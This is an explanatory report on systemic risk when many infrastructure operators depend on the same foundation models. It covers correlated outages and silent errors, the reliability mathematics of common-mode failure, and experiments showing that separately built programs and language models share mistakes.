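# Common-mode failure when infrastructure operators rely on the same few foundation models

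## How many operators come to depend on one AI model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many organisations adapt to many tasks. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Banks, hospitals and utilities use these models to draft letters, summarise records, sort alerts and write software. Few companies can afford to build the leading models, so otherwise unrelated organisations often rely on the same one, and a fault in it can affect them all. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several systems fail in the same way from the same cause.

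Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) and warned that everyone who builds on such a model inherits its defects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that the number of foundation models stays small because training is expensive and larger models continue to bring enough benefit to justify the expense, so well-funded developers build the most capable ones. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because their training data overlap and because developers may train new models on text that older models produced. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely similar ones.

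An operator is an organisation that runs an essential service, such as a bank, a hospital or a water company. A deployment is an operator's use of a model for a particular task, including the operator's own prompts (the instructions that accompany each request), data, controls and staff. A hospital that uses one model both to draft replies to patients and to suggest billing codes has two deployments. Before the drafting tool goes live, the hospital should ask how often the drafts are wrong, whether a clinician reads them before they go out, and what staff will do when the tool is down. The answers make up a deployment assessment, which is a judgement of how likely one deployment, taken on its own, is to fail and with what consequences. The hospital is right to ask these questions, but they don't cover what the same model is doing at the same time at other operators, such as another hospital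 or a bank.

### Common-cause and common-mode failure

A Boeing 787 has four main control units for the generators on its engines. Boeing found a software fault in these units during laboratory testing, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described in the Federal Register (2015) when it ordered airlines to act. A counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If mechanics had powered up all four units at the same time, all four would enter that mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, regardless of the phase of flight.

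Having four units protects against a fault in one of them, but not against a fault that all four share. An inspector examining any one unit could have found that it had worked correctly for eight months and had three others as backup. Once Boeing knew of the fault, the interim remedy was to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which the FAA estimated would cost $85 each time.

The 787 fault fits the definition of common-mode failure in Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, which requires two or more systems to fail in the same manner because of a single event or cause. Common-cause failure is a broader term. The standards reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* define it as the failure of different items from the same direct cause within a relatively short time, where none of the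 failures is a consequence of another. This excludes domino effects, but the items may fail in different ways. For example, if an outage cuts off a model, a hospital's drafting tool might show an error message while a bank's alert system falls back on older rules and floods its investigators with false alarms. These failures have a common cause but not a common mode. If the model stays up and misreads the same kind of sentence for both operators, the failure is also common-mode.

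Usage varies. One of those standards calls "common mode" an imprecise term, and the international technical report quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures* allows common-mode failures to have different causes. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that no standard definition exists, but it counts common-cause failures among the major contributors to the risk of running nuclear plants.

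### The layers under a deployment

Operators may share suppliers at some layers of the AI supply chain and not at others. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) divides the chain into five layers. The bottom layer is specialised chips, which carry out thousands of calculations at once. Above it are cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out computing power, followed by the training data, the foundation model and the application that a person uses. In a hospital or a bank, that application often comes from a software vendor that resells the model inside its own product.

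Concentration, meaning the share of all use that goes to the few largest suppliers, is high in the chips and cloud services beneath AI models. Gambacorta and Shreeti report that Nvidia has over 90% of the chip market and three companies have nearly three-quarters of the cloud market. A handful of firms also dominate the model layer, although over 300 models are available.

How far a fault spreads depends on the layer in which it occurs. A cloud failure stops every model that runs on the affected machines, whoever developed it. A flaw in a model is present on every cloud that hosts it. A gap in widely used training data could affect several developers' models, while a badly written prompt inside a vendor's product harms only that vendor's customers. The large technology companies sell cloud services, train models and build applications, so an operator that changes supplier in one layer may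 still depend on the same company in another. Operators that use different suppliers in one layer may also share a supplier in another, as when two hospitals run rival models on the same cloud or two banks call the same model from different clouds.

Financial regulators call the suppliers further down such a chain nth-party providers. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives the chip maker as an example. Some financial institutions buy chips directly, but many more depend on the chip maker only through their cloud provider. The FSB counts these chains among the hardest dependencies to assess, because they are complex and a bank has little ability to monitor an AI company. With pre-trained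 models, there is often no formal contract either.

An operator can shorten the chain with an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. This improves substitutability, which is how quickly and fully an operator can replace a supplier without losing the service, and an outage at the developer no longer affects the operator. But operators that download the same file still share any flaws in the model.

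### Two requests, one service

Ochsner Health, a hospital system in Louisiana, uses record software from Epic, the company behind the MyChart patient portal. The American Medical Association's *Never terse, always on* reports that Ochsner worked with Epic to bring in OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. When a patient sends a doctor several paragraphs with a worrying symptom buried in the middle, the tool flags it for the clinician. The request passes from Ochsner to Epic's software, then to Azure, and then to the model. Epic also uses the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, in its tool for exploring clinical data (Microsoft, 2023).

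When a bank's fraud investigator asks Sensa Copilot for help with a suspicious transfer, the request also goes to Azure OpenAI, according to Microsoft's account of the product. The software company SymphonyAI designed Sensa Copilot for teams that investigate fraud and money laundering at global financial institutions, and expects it to make investigations 60 to 70 percent faster.

The hospital deals with Epic and the bank with SymphonyAI. They have different regulators and no reason to talk to each other about software, but their requests go to the same service. Azure offers several OpenAI models, so the two products may call different versions on a given day. An outage of the whole service would affect both products, while a flaw in one model version would affect both only if they were both using that version.

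Newer products repeat the pattern with Claude. FIS (2026), which keeps transaction and account records for thousands of financial institutions, announced an AI agent for money-laundering investigations that uses Claude for its reasoning. The agent gathers evidence from a bank's systems, compares the activity with known patterns of crime and passes the riskiest cases to an investigator, who decides. BMO and Amalgamated Bank are the first to work with it. In health care, Fierce Healthcare's *Elation Health embeds Anthropic's Claude into EHR to power chart summaries* reports that Elation has put Claude into an electronic health record (EHR) system that more than 46,000 clinicians use. Those clinicians work in primary care, not in hospitals, but they rely on the same family of models as the banks do, through a different vendor.

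FIS also plans agents for credit decisions, customer onboarding and fraud prevention, all running on Claude. A bank that bought them all and assessed each one separately could overlook that they depend on the same model.

Operators can also depend on a model more loosely, through software that their suppliers built with its help. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, a customer interview, Hain describes how Epic's staff use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A hospital that sends its patient messages to an OpenAI model may therefore run record software built partly with the help of an Anthropic model. This dependence is much weaker than the others, because a mistake in the code would have to get past Epic's checks before it reached a hospital. The hospital would still find the dependence very hard to trace.

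Vendors often name the model they use, as FIS did with Claude in a press release. An operator can also ask its vendor which model a product uses and whose cloud it runs on. But the vendor can't tell it who else depends on that model through other vendors, for which tasks, and with what fallback. A water or electricity company that buys software from such a vendor would be in the same position, though this is an inference from how vendors sell, because the documented chains above come from finance and health care.

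### Stoppages, changes and silent failures

If the developer's servers or the cloud service they run on goes down, every product that calls the shared model gets an error or no answer.

Developers often replace models, and they can retire a version or cut off a customer's access. Snider (2026) gives a timeline of one health provider's project to draft replies to patients inside Epic. The project started in July 2024, and staff validated 200 messages that August, when the tool moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By April 2026 it had gone through GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1. Clinicians would regard this as one tool, but it had used five models in less than two years. Validating one model gives only indirect evidence about the next, so a deployment assessment goes out of date whenever the model changes. When operators share an upgrade path, their assessments go out of date at the same time.

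A model can also keep running but give wrong or degraded output, which is a silent failure. When many operators get the same wrong output more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, their errors are correlated.

Operators notice stoppages and withdrawals quickly. Screens show errors, drafts fail to appear, staff call the help desk, and within minutes operators can find out from each other or from the supplier that the problem is not local. Outsiders can also compare the start and end times of an outage with other data. The FSB cites early research that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, return variance and the gap between buying and selling prices. Most model changes are visible too, through a notice, a new version number or requests that suddenly fail, but an update that only makes answers slightly worse is a silent failure.

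A silent failure gives no such signal, and it can look ordinary from inside any one operator. Suppose twenty banks use the same model to help close fraud alerts, and each bank rechecks a hundred closed alerts a month and finds two that its staff should have pursued. That error rate may be well within what each bank's deployment assessment allowed for. Only someone who compares all forty cases can notice that they involve the same trick, which the model consistently mistakes for normal business. No single bank has the data to make that comparison, and meanwhile a criminal who finds the trick can use it at all twenty banks.

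Human review offers only limited protection against mistakes that many hospitals share. Hain says that hospitals have to monitor for clinicians who send every AI draft unedited and for those who never use a draft, since both are using the tool wrongly. Such monitoring can catch careless use in one hospital, but it can't show that clinicians in fifty other hospitals are correcting, or missing, the same mistake.

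The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop where practitioners from banks and technology companies drew a similar distinction between visible and invisible risks. They said that trouble after an outage can spread within minutes, while correlated errors build up gradually and may show only when someone compares firms. These are the members' opinions, not Bank policy, and they rest more on reasoning than on recorded incidents. The reasoning is sound, though, and it exposes a problem with the engineering definition of common-cause failure, which requires failures to occur "within a relatively short time". An outage meets that condition, but a shared error that surfaces at one bank in March and another in October may not, even though both failures have the same cause.

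### From cloud services to AI models

Regulators were worried about shared suppliers before shared models. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, has monitored how many firms rely on the same outside suppliers since 2017, and on cloud providers in particular since 2018. In 2021 the committee concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could increase the risk to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly. Parliament created the legal framework for that oversight in 2023.

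The timeline of the FSB's AI work in Oezcan (2025) starts with a report on AI and machine learning in November 2017, followed by reports on financial stability in 2024 and monitoring in 2025. By 2024 the FSB listed dependence on a few outside suppliers among the main AI-related vulnerabilities, and in 2025 it applied its general 2023 toolkit for outside suppliers to generative AI. It also noted that financial institutions still appeared to make limited use of generative AI in critical functions.

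The cloud precedent applies well to stoppages but less well to silent failures, because a cloud provider mostly runs its customers' own programs, whereas a model supplies part of the judgement. A bank that rents a server still decides how to score a suspicious payment. When several banks use the same model to weigh the evidence, they all get part of their scoring from the same outside source.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, partly because agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs. They discuss agents inside one organisation, which controls all of them and can test them together. Nobody has that control over the agents of a hospital, a bank and a water company that happen to use the same model.

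If twenty hospitals each lose a tool for one day a year, they can send patients or work to one another when the outages fall on different days, but not when they all fall on the same day. Each hospital's own deployment assessment would give the same figure in both cases, one day a year, so adding up the assessments could miss part of the risk even if every one is correct.

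## When simultaneous failures cost more than separate ones

Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on an AI tool that is down one day in 100. An average of one hospital per day is without its tool, whether the outages are scattered or all fall on the same day.

### The average and the spread

Let N be the number of operators, p the probability that each one fails on a given day, and K the number that fail that day. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two operators, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The expected value of K is Np whatever r is, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are correlated.

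The variance, which measures how widely K swings around its average, does depend on r. Each operator contributes p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of operators adds a further rp(1 − p). The total is:

Var(K) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

For the hospitals, the variance is 0.99 when r is 0, about 10.8 when r is 0.1, and 99 when r is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the variance substantially because the formula multiplies it by 99.

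As the number of operators N grows, the variance of the fraction that fails, K/N, shrinks towards zero if failures are independent. If failures are correlated, it levels off at rp(1 − p), so adding operators cannot remove the risk. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) predicts a similar floor for markets with many AI traders.

If harm is proportional to K, expected harm depends only on Np, so correlation doesn't change it. Correlation does concentrate the harm into fewer, worse days, which matters to whoever has to pay for the worst day, such as an insurer or a health ministry.

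If harm grows faster than K, the long-run total rises too. Suppose harm equals K squared, so that ten outages on ten different days cause a total harm of 10, while ten on the same day cause 100. The expected value of K squared is the variance of K plus the square of its average, which is 1.99 when r is 0, about 11.8 when r is 0.1, and 100 when r is 1.

In its deployment assessment, each hospital would record a 1 percent chance of a harm of 1, and the 100 assessments would add up to an expected harm of 1. That sum would be right only if no two outages ever fell on the same day. With independent outages, the true figure is about twice the sum, because some outages coincide by chance. With a correlation of 0.1 it is almost twelve times the sum, and with a fully shared system it is 100 times, although no hospital has made a mistake.

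### Why harm may grow faster or more slowly than the number of failures

Squaring K keeps the arithmetic simple, but nobody has shown that real harm grows with the square of K. Still, there is good reason to expect harm to grow faster than the number of failures. One reason is that spare capacity runs out. If a region's hospitals can absorb the patients of five neighbours, the first five outages cause delays and the sixth leaves patients with nowhere to go. Services also depend on one another. A hospital can work around a broken record system more easily when its pharmacy, bank and water supplier are working.

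A more fully described case comes from finance. A central counterparty stands between the buyers and sellers of securities and guarantees their trades, and its clearing members are the firms that post collateral with it. *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021), an article from the EU's securities regulator, describes what happens if several members lose their systems together. Members that can't post collateral are in default, so the counterparty sells off their positions, possibly at fire-sale prices, and their clients must find another member to clear through or cancel their trades. Clients can probably find another member if only one is down, but they have few to choose from if many are down at once.

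Failures can also cause further failures in a cascade. *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks* lists bank defaults and power-grid overloads among the processes that researchers model as cascades. A shared fault that disables many operators at once gives a cascade many more initial failures than a fault at one operator would, though the failures that follow are not common-cause failures.

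Other effects reduce the harm from simultaneous failures. A fault in a shared model needs only one diagnosis, where twenty unrelated faults would need twenty, and the supplier's repair then reaches every operator. Harm can also level off. For example, once a market has closed, one more bank with a failed system adds little. A single repair helps less with a silent failure, because harm builds up at every operator until somebody finds the fault.

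### How reliable a shared supplier must be

Comparing separate and shared systems at the same p biases the comparison against the shared supplier, because operators often choose it in order to fail less. FSB's *Third-party dependencies in cloud services* (2019) acknowledged that cloud companies may be significantly more resilient than a single institution's own systems, because they spread their sites over several regions and spend heavily on security. It found no immediate risk to financial stability from cloud use at that time.

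If the shared system fails with probability q on a given day and takes all 100 hospitals down with it, the expected harm under the squared rule is 10,000q. The expected harm from 100 separate systems is 1.99, so the two are equal when q is 0.000199, or about one day in 5,000. Each separate system fails one day in 100, so the shared system must fail about 50 times less often, or once in nearly 14 years, to match their expected harm.

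The answer changes a great deal with the shape of harm:

| Harm grows in line with | Expected harm, 100 separate systems | Expected harm, one shared system with the same p | Break-even for the shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| √K | 0.77 | 0.10 | may fail nearly 8 times as often |
| K | 1 | 1 | may fail equally often |
| K^1.5 | 1.37 | 10 | must fail about 7 times less often |
| K² | 1.99 | 100 | must fail about 50 times less often |

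Under the squared rule, the break-even ratio is N/(1 − p + Np). It falls as failures become more common. If each hospital's own tool broke down one day in ten, a shared system would need to fail only about nine times less often, since the separate failures would often coincide anyway. The ratio also falls when sharing is partial. If moving to a common supplier raises r to 0.1 rather than 1, the hospitals break even when each fails between five and six times less often than before.

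Asensio and colleagues apply real data to a more detailed version of this comparison. They model 20 clearing members that either run their own systems or spread themselves over five cloud providers, and they count an event as systemic when at least three members are down at once. They had no outage records for the members themselves, so they used records from ten central counterparties instead, and took the cloud figures from Google Cloud's reports for 2016 to 2020. In a given hour, a firm's own system had a 0.18 percent chance of breaking down, compared with 0.056 percent for the cloud. But a broken system had a 78 percent chance of being repaired within the next hour if it was the firm's own, and only 24 percent if it was the cloud. These differences roughly cancel, so each firm has about the same total downtime either way. With the cloud, though, several firms go down together and stay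 down for longer. They conclude that a cloud provider must be significantly more resilient than its clients before the system as a whole gets safer.

The length of outages makes a large difference. If only outages of eight hours or more do systemic damage, the chance that three independent firms have one at the same time is extremely small, and a cloud provider would have to be almost perfectly reliable to keep the risk as low. At the article's repair rates, about one in 40,000 outages of a firm's own system lasts that long, compared with one in seven cloud outages. When only long outages do systemic damage, the provider can do more good by speeding up repairs than by preventing incidents.

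The model probably makes the cloud look worse than it is, because it treats outages at firms with their own systems as independent. Asensio and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption overstates the extra risk from sharing. Cloud reliability may also have changed since 2020.

In the same model, a second cloud provider as backup removes most of the added risk. A firm may still choose not to pay for one, because much of the benefit goes to other firms. Asensio and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to require it. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* describes a similar conflict over what banks invest in. A bank that diversifies lowers its own chance of failure, but if many banks diversify in similar ways, they end up with similar assets. The conflict arises when a regulator gives extra weight to avoiding several bank failures at once, meaning that harm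 grows faster than K.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have quantified shared failures since the 1970s, mostly for backup equipment. Their standard tool, the beta-factor model, attributes a fraction β of a component's failures to causes that affect every similar component at once, and the remaining 1 − β to causes that affect one component alone. If λ is the total failure rate, the shared rate is βλ and the individual rate is (1 − β)λ.

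Suppose two pumps each fail with probability 0.01. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 occasions. If β is 0.1, shared causes alone make both fail once in 1,000 occasions, and the joint probability is about eleven times the independent figure. A third pump would cut the independent figure to one in a million, but under the beta-factor model the chance of losing all three stays at about one in 1,000.

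The same scheme applies to the 100 hospitals. With a β of 0.1, all of them lose their tools together on about one day in 1,000, and at other times their outages occur independently. The correlation r is then almost exactly 0.1, so the expected harm under the squared rule is again close to 11.8. About 10 of that comes from the shared outages.

Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2023), in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, traced the β-factor model to a 1974 proposal for the nuclear industry and found 20 variants. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends the model for electronic safety systems and gives separate factors for dangerous failures that diagnostic tests detect and for those they miss. The same distinction would be useful for AI models, where an outage and a silent failure may spread very differently. According to the review, the original β-factor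 model predicts reliability well for two components but is too pessimistic for larger systems, and several variants exist to correct this. The original could be considerably too pessimistic for 100 operators, because some will have a fallback or won't be using the affected feature that day.

Engineers get β and similar factors either from experts, who score a system's defences, or from failure records. US nuclear plants have some of the best records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Idaho National Laboratory uses them to estimate what share of failure events disables exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. For one category of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1 percent of failure events disable two pumps. Among events caused by something in the environment, such as heat or debris, the share is about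 3.5 percent.

Even these estimates are becoming harder to make because common-cause failures have become rare. The database has 164 for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, including two in which every component in the group failed completely. The records also cover components within a single reactor unit. Ma and colleagues report a concern that the same factors would be too high for equipment in different units, which probably has less in common. A β for AI tools would have to hold across separate organisations, where the coupling could be weaker still or, if they all call one model, much stronger.

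### Why separately built programs fail together

The obvious defence against a shared fault is to have different teams build different systems. NASA considered this for flight-control software in the 1980s. Several teams would write programs to the same specification, and the aircraft would follow the majority. If the programs failed independently, a few would be enough for extremely high reliability.

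Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that is too much to hope for, even if the teams never speak to one another. Imagine every program that competent teams might write to the specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that get it wrong. This is the difficulty of the input. Pick one program at random and feed it a random input, and it fails with probability p, the average difficulty. Pick two programs independently and give them the same input, and both fail with probability θ(x) squared, averaged over the inputs. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so:

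P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. On half the tosses, each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and on the other half, each has a 0.6 chance. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 0.26. It is higher because both coins face the same conditions, even though neither toss influences the other.

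When failures are rare, even a weak correlation between them can make joint failures much more common. In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, every program handles about 99 percent of inputs correctly, a few inputs cause up to a tenth of the programs to fail, and the average failure probability is about 2 in 10,000. Two such programs fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts, although the correlation between their failures is only about 0.03. Designers would need 17 programs to get the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula. Diversity would still make five programs about 100 times more reliable than one, but this gain is far smaller than the formula predicts.

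Eckhardt and Lee chose those difficulty figures for illustration because hardly any measurements existed. Their result is also an average over all possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair may have no faults in common.

For foundation models, the developers correspond to the programming teams and the requests to the inputs. A garbled referral letter or a new kind of fraud may be hard for any model, so two hospitals or two banks that buy from rival developers can still make the same mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways, and researchers have begun to measure how often different language models make the same errors. The aircraft's programs all receive the same input at the same moment, but operators receive their own inputs. Shared difficulty therefore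 produces simultaneous failures only when the same kind of hard case reaches many operators at about the same time, as happens with a new fraud scheme but not with a single garbled letter.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's approach to programs that improve through debugging. It examines the trade-off that debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Developers who debug against the same test cases tend to remove the same faults and leave the same ones behind.

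### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

Besides causing simultaneous outages and errors, sharing a model can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing has gone wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The evaluators judge independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining applicant.

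A simplified hiring case shows how this can go wrong. Two firms choose from the same three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding applicant first 80 percent of the time and last the other 20 percent. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 90 percent of the time and last the other 10 percent. If both firms use human evaluators who err independently, the outstanding applicant misses out only when both evaluators err. One of the firms therefore hires that applicant 96 percent of the time, which gives each firm a 48 percent chance.

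If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant rises to 54 percent and its rival's falls to 44 percent. The rival then switches too, because doing so raises its chance to 45 percent. Both firms now use the more accurate method, but if the algorithm overlooks the outstanding applicant, both miss that person. The chance that one of them makes the hire has dropped from 96 to 90 percent, and each firm is worse off than when it started, but neither can improve its chance by switching back alone.

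Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers a much wider range of cases, under two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either list must still be better, on average, than the person in second place on it. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the firm that chooses first uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the firms would make better hires in total if both used human evaluators.

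The theorem shows that this can happen, but the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, the total value of the hires falls by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms, each firm's result drops from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. Sharing also gives the better result when the algorithm is accurate enough, which in the simplified case means above 96 percent.

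The setting is also narrow, and fits lenders that compete for the same borrowers better than hospitals that draft letters to different patients. Losing a second check is a more general problem, though. Suppose a criminal's transfer passes through two banks. If each bank independently catches 80 percent of such transfers, together they catch 96 percent. If both instead use the same model on the same evidence, and that model catches 90 percent, together they still catch only 90 percent. Eckhardt and Lee's result is a reason to treat the 96 percent as an upper limit, since a transfer that one bank's system misses is likely to be hard for the other's to catch.

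*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the case against monoculture, the use of one algorithm for all the decisions in a domain, and concludes that several common objections fail and the rest are not decisive. It casts doubt on the claim that monoculture raises the risk of some people being rejected everywhere, and argues against relying on a quick analogy with crop failure. The paper is about the treatment of people who face a decision, such as applicants. The argument about hospitals with nowhere to send their patients is separate and depends on how harm grows with K.

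### Training models whose errors do not coincide

Perhaps developers can reduce shared errors by training models to err on different inputs. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with a single dataset can produce several models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same case. They measure the probability that all k models misclassify a given input. With k separate datasets, the models' errors would be independent, and this probability would be the single-model error rate raised to the power k.

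How close a developer can get with one dataset depends on where the errors come from. Some come from gaps in the data. Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, and the dataset holds 1,000 records. There is a 37 percent chance that the dataset includes nobody from the group, in which case retraining on the same records cannot teach any of the models about that group. Cutting the chance to 1 percent takes about 4,600 records, and cutting it to 0.1 percent takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, pushing the joint error down to a level γ requires the data to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ.

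Other errors come from random choices in the training procedure, such as its starting point, and retraining can help with those. The proof assumes the procedure is pointwise replicable, meaning that if the random choices stay the same and only the sample of data changes, the prediction for any given input almost always stays the same. Let ρ be the chance that the prediction changes, and let q be the chance, assumed to be below one half, that a single trained model gets the input wrong. Then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets, the chance that k models trained with fresh random choices all get it wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)^k. If q is 5 percent and ρ is 1 percent, the bound for five models is about 3 in 10,000 and holds for at least 90 percent of datasets.

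Requiring replicable training produces variety because it confines errors to a few unlucky random choices, and five fresh draws are unlikely to all be unlucky. But replicable training needs a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues find that a developer who doesn't need replicability for other reasons usually does better to divide a larger dataset into separate parts and train one model on each. In one idealised setting, two models trained on separate halves of a dataset have a better guarantee against joint error than one model trained on the whole and used twice.

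An appendix covers the case closest to that of hospitals and banks, in which several models share a pretrained base and differ only in later training. The result has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's. If the quality of the base varies from one training run to another, models that share a base fail together at least as often as models with separate bases, and usually more often. Suppose nine bases in ten have a 1 percent error rate on some kind of input, and the tenth has a 50 percent error rate. Five operators that each drew a base separately would all be wrong less than once in a million cases. If the five share one base, they are all wrong about three times in 1,000, because one time in ten they all have the bad base. Retraining only the later stages can't generally remove a blind spot in the base, so operators that adapt the same foundation model with their own data shouldn't expect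 this to make their errors independent.

These results are for models that sort inputs into two classes, such as approve and reject. Cohen and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work.

### What the formulas leave open

This mathematics does not determine the value of r for real operators. Estimating it would require failure records from many operators, with the shared causes marked. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that such records build up slowly. For silent failures, the records would also have to include errors that no single operator had noticed.

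Even with a good estimate of r, the frequency of the worst days would be uncertain. Among the 100 hospitals, a correlation of 0.1 can arise because one fault hits all of them on one day in 1,000, or because conditions vary smoothly from day to day, with many slightly bad days and very few terrible ones. In a standard model of the second case, the average, the variance and the expected squared harm are the same as in the first, but days on which at least half the hospitals fail are more than ten times rarer. To estimate how often such days will occur, a government would need to know how the shared faults arise as well as how strongly the failures correlate.

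How harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures is harder still to estimate. A hospital can estimate the harm from losing a tool for a day while its neighbours are working normally, because that happens. It has little or no experience of losing the tool on the same day as 50 others, so any figure for that day is an extrapolation. For 100 operators, a shared supplier has to be seven times as reliable as the systems it replaces if harm grows as K^1.5, and fifty times as reliable if it grows as K².

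## Tests of whether different language models make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that separately written programs will often fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote the same program without discussing it with each other. The program was the decision-making part of a simple anti-missile system, which checks radar points against fifteen geometric conditions. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each student so that the screening wouldn't remove the faults they had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

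Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. Programs from both universities contained the shared faults, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of them. One shared fault was that more than one programmer remembered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line.

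Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and acknowledged that using more versions might still be reliable enough. Supporters of the method criticized the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They gave the original specification to five agent products running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and asked each model to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. The other 21 had 429 coincident failures, against an expected 115. Many made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead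 of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification called for. The two circles are very different for a long, thin triangle. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent products, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they consider strong evidence for the method. But one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the single programs average about 173, so the gain is less impressive than it first appears. Voting protects well against one program that is much worse than the rest, but it can't help when two of the three share a mistake.

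### When two models are both wrong

Most operators use a language model to read and judge text, so programs are a special case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

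The first dataset came from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The second dataset came from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Average agreement there was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. The chance figures are probably too low, because question writers include plausible wrong options that would attract even models with nothing in common.

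Some pairs of models were more alike than any buyer could have guessed. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer both missed about 22 percent of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

A regression then estimated how much different factors raise two models' agreement on wrong answers. On Helm, which includes many of the well-known commercial models, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, where most models are open-weight, a shared company added 7 points, a shared base architecture 8, and high accuracy in both models 5. An operator that uses only the best commercial models therefore gets little extra independence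 by buying from two companies.

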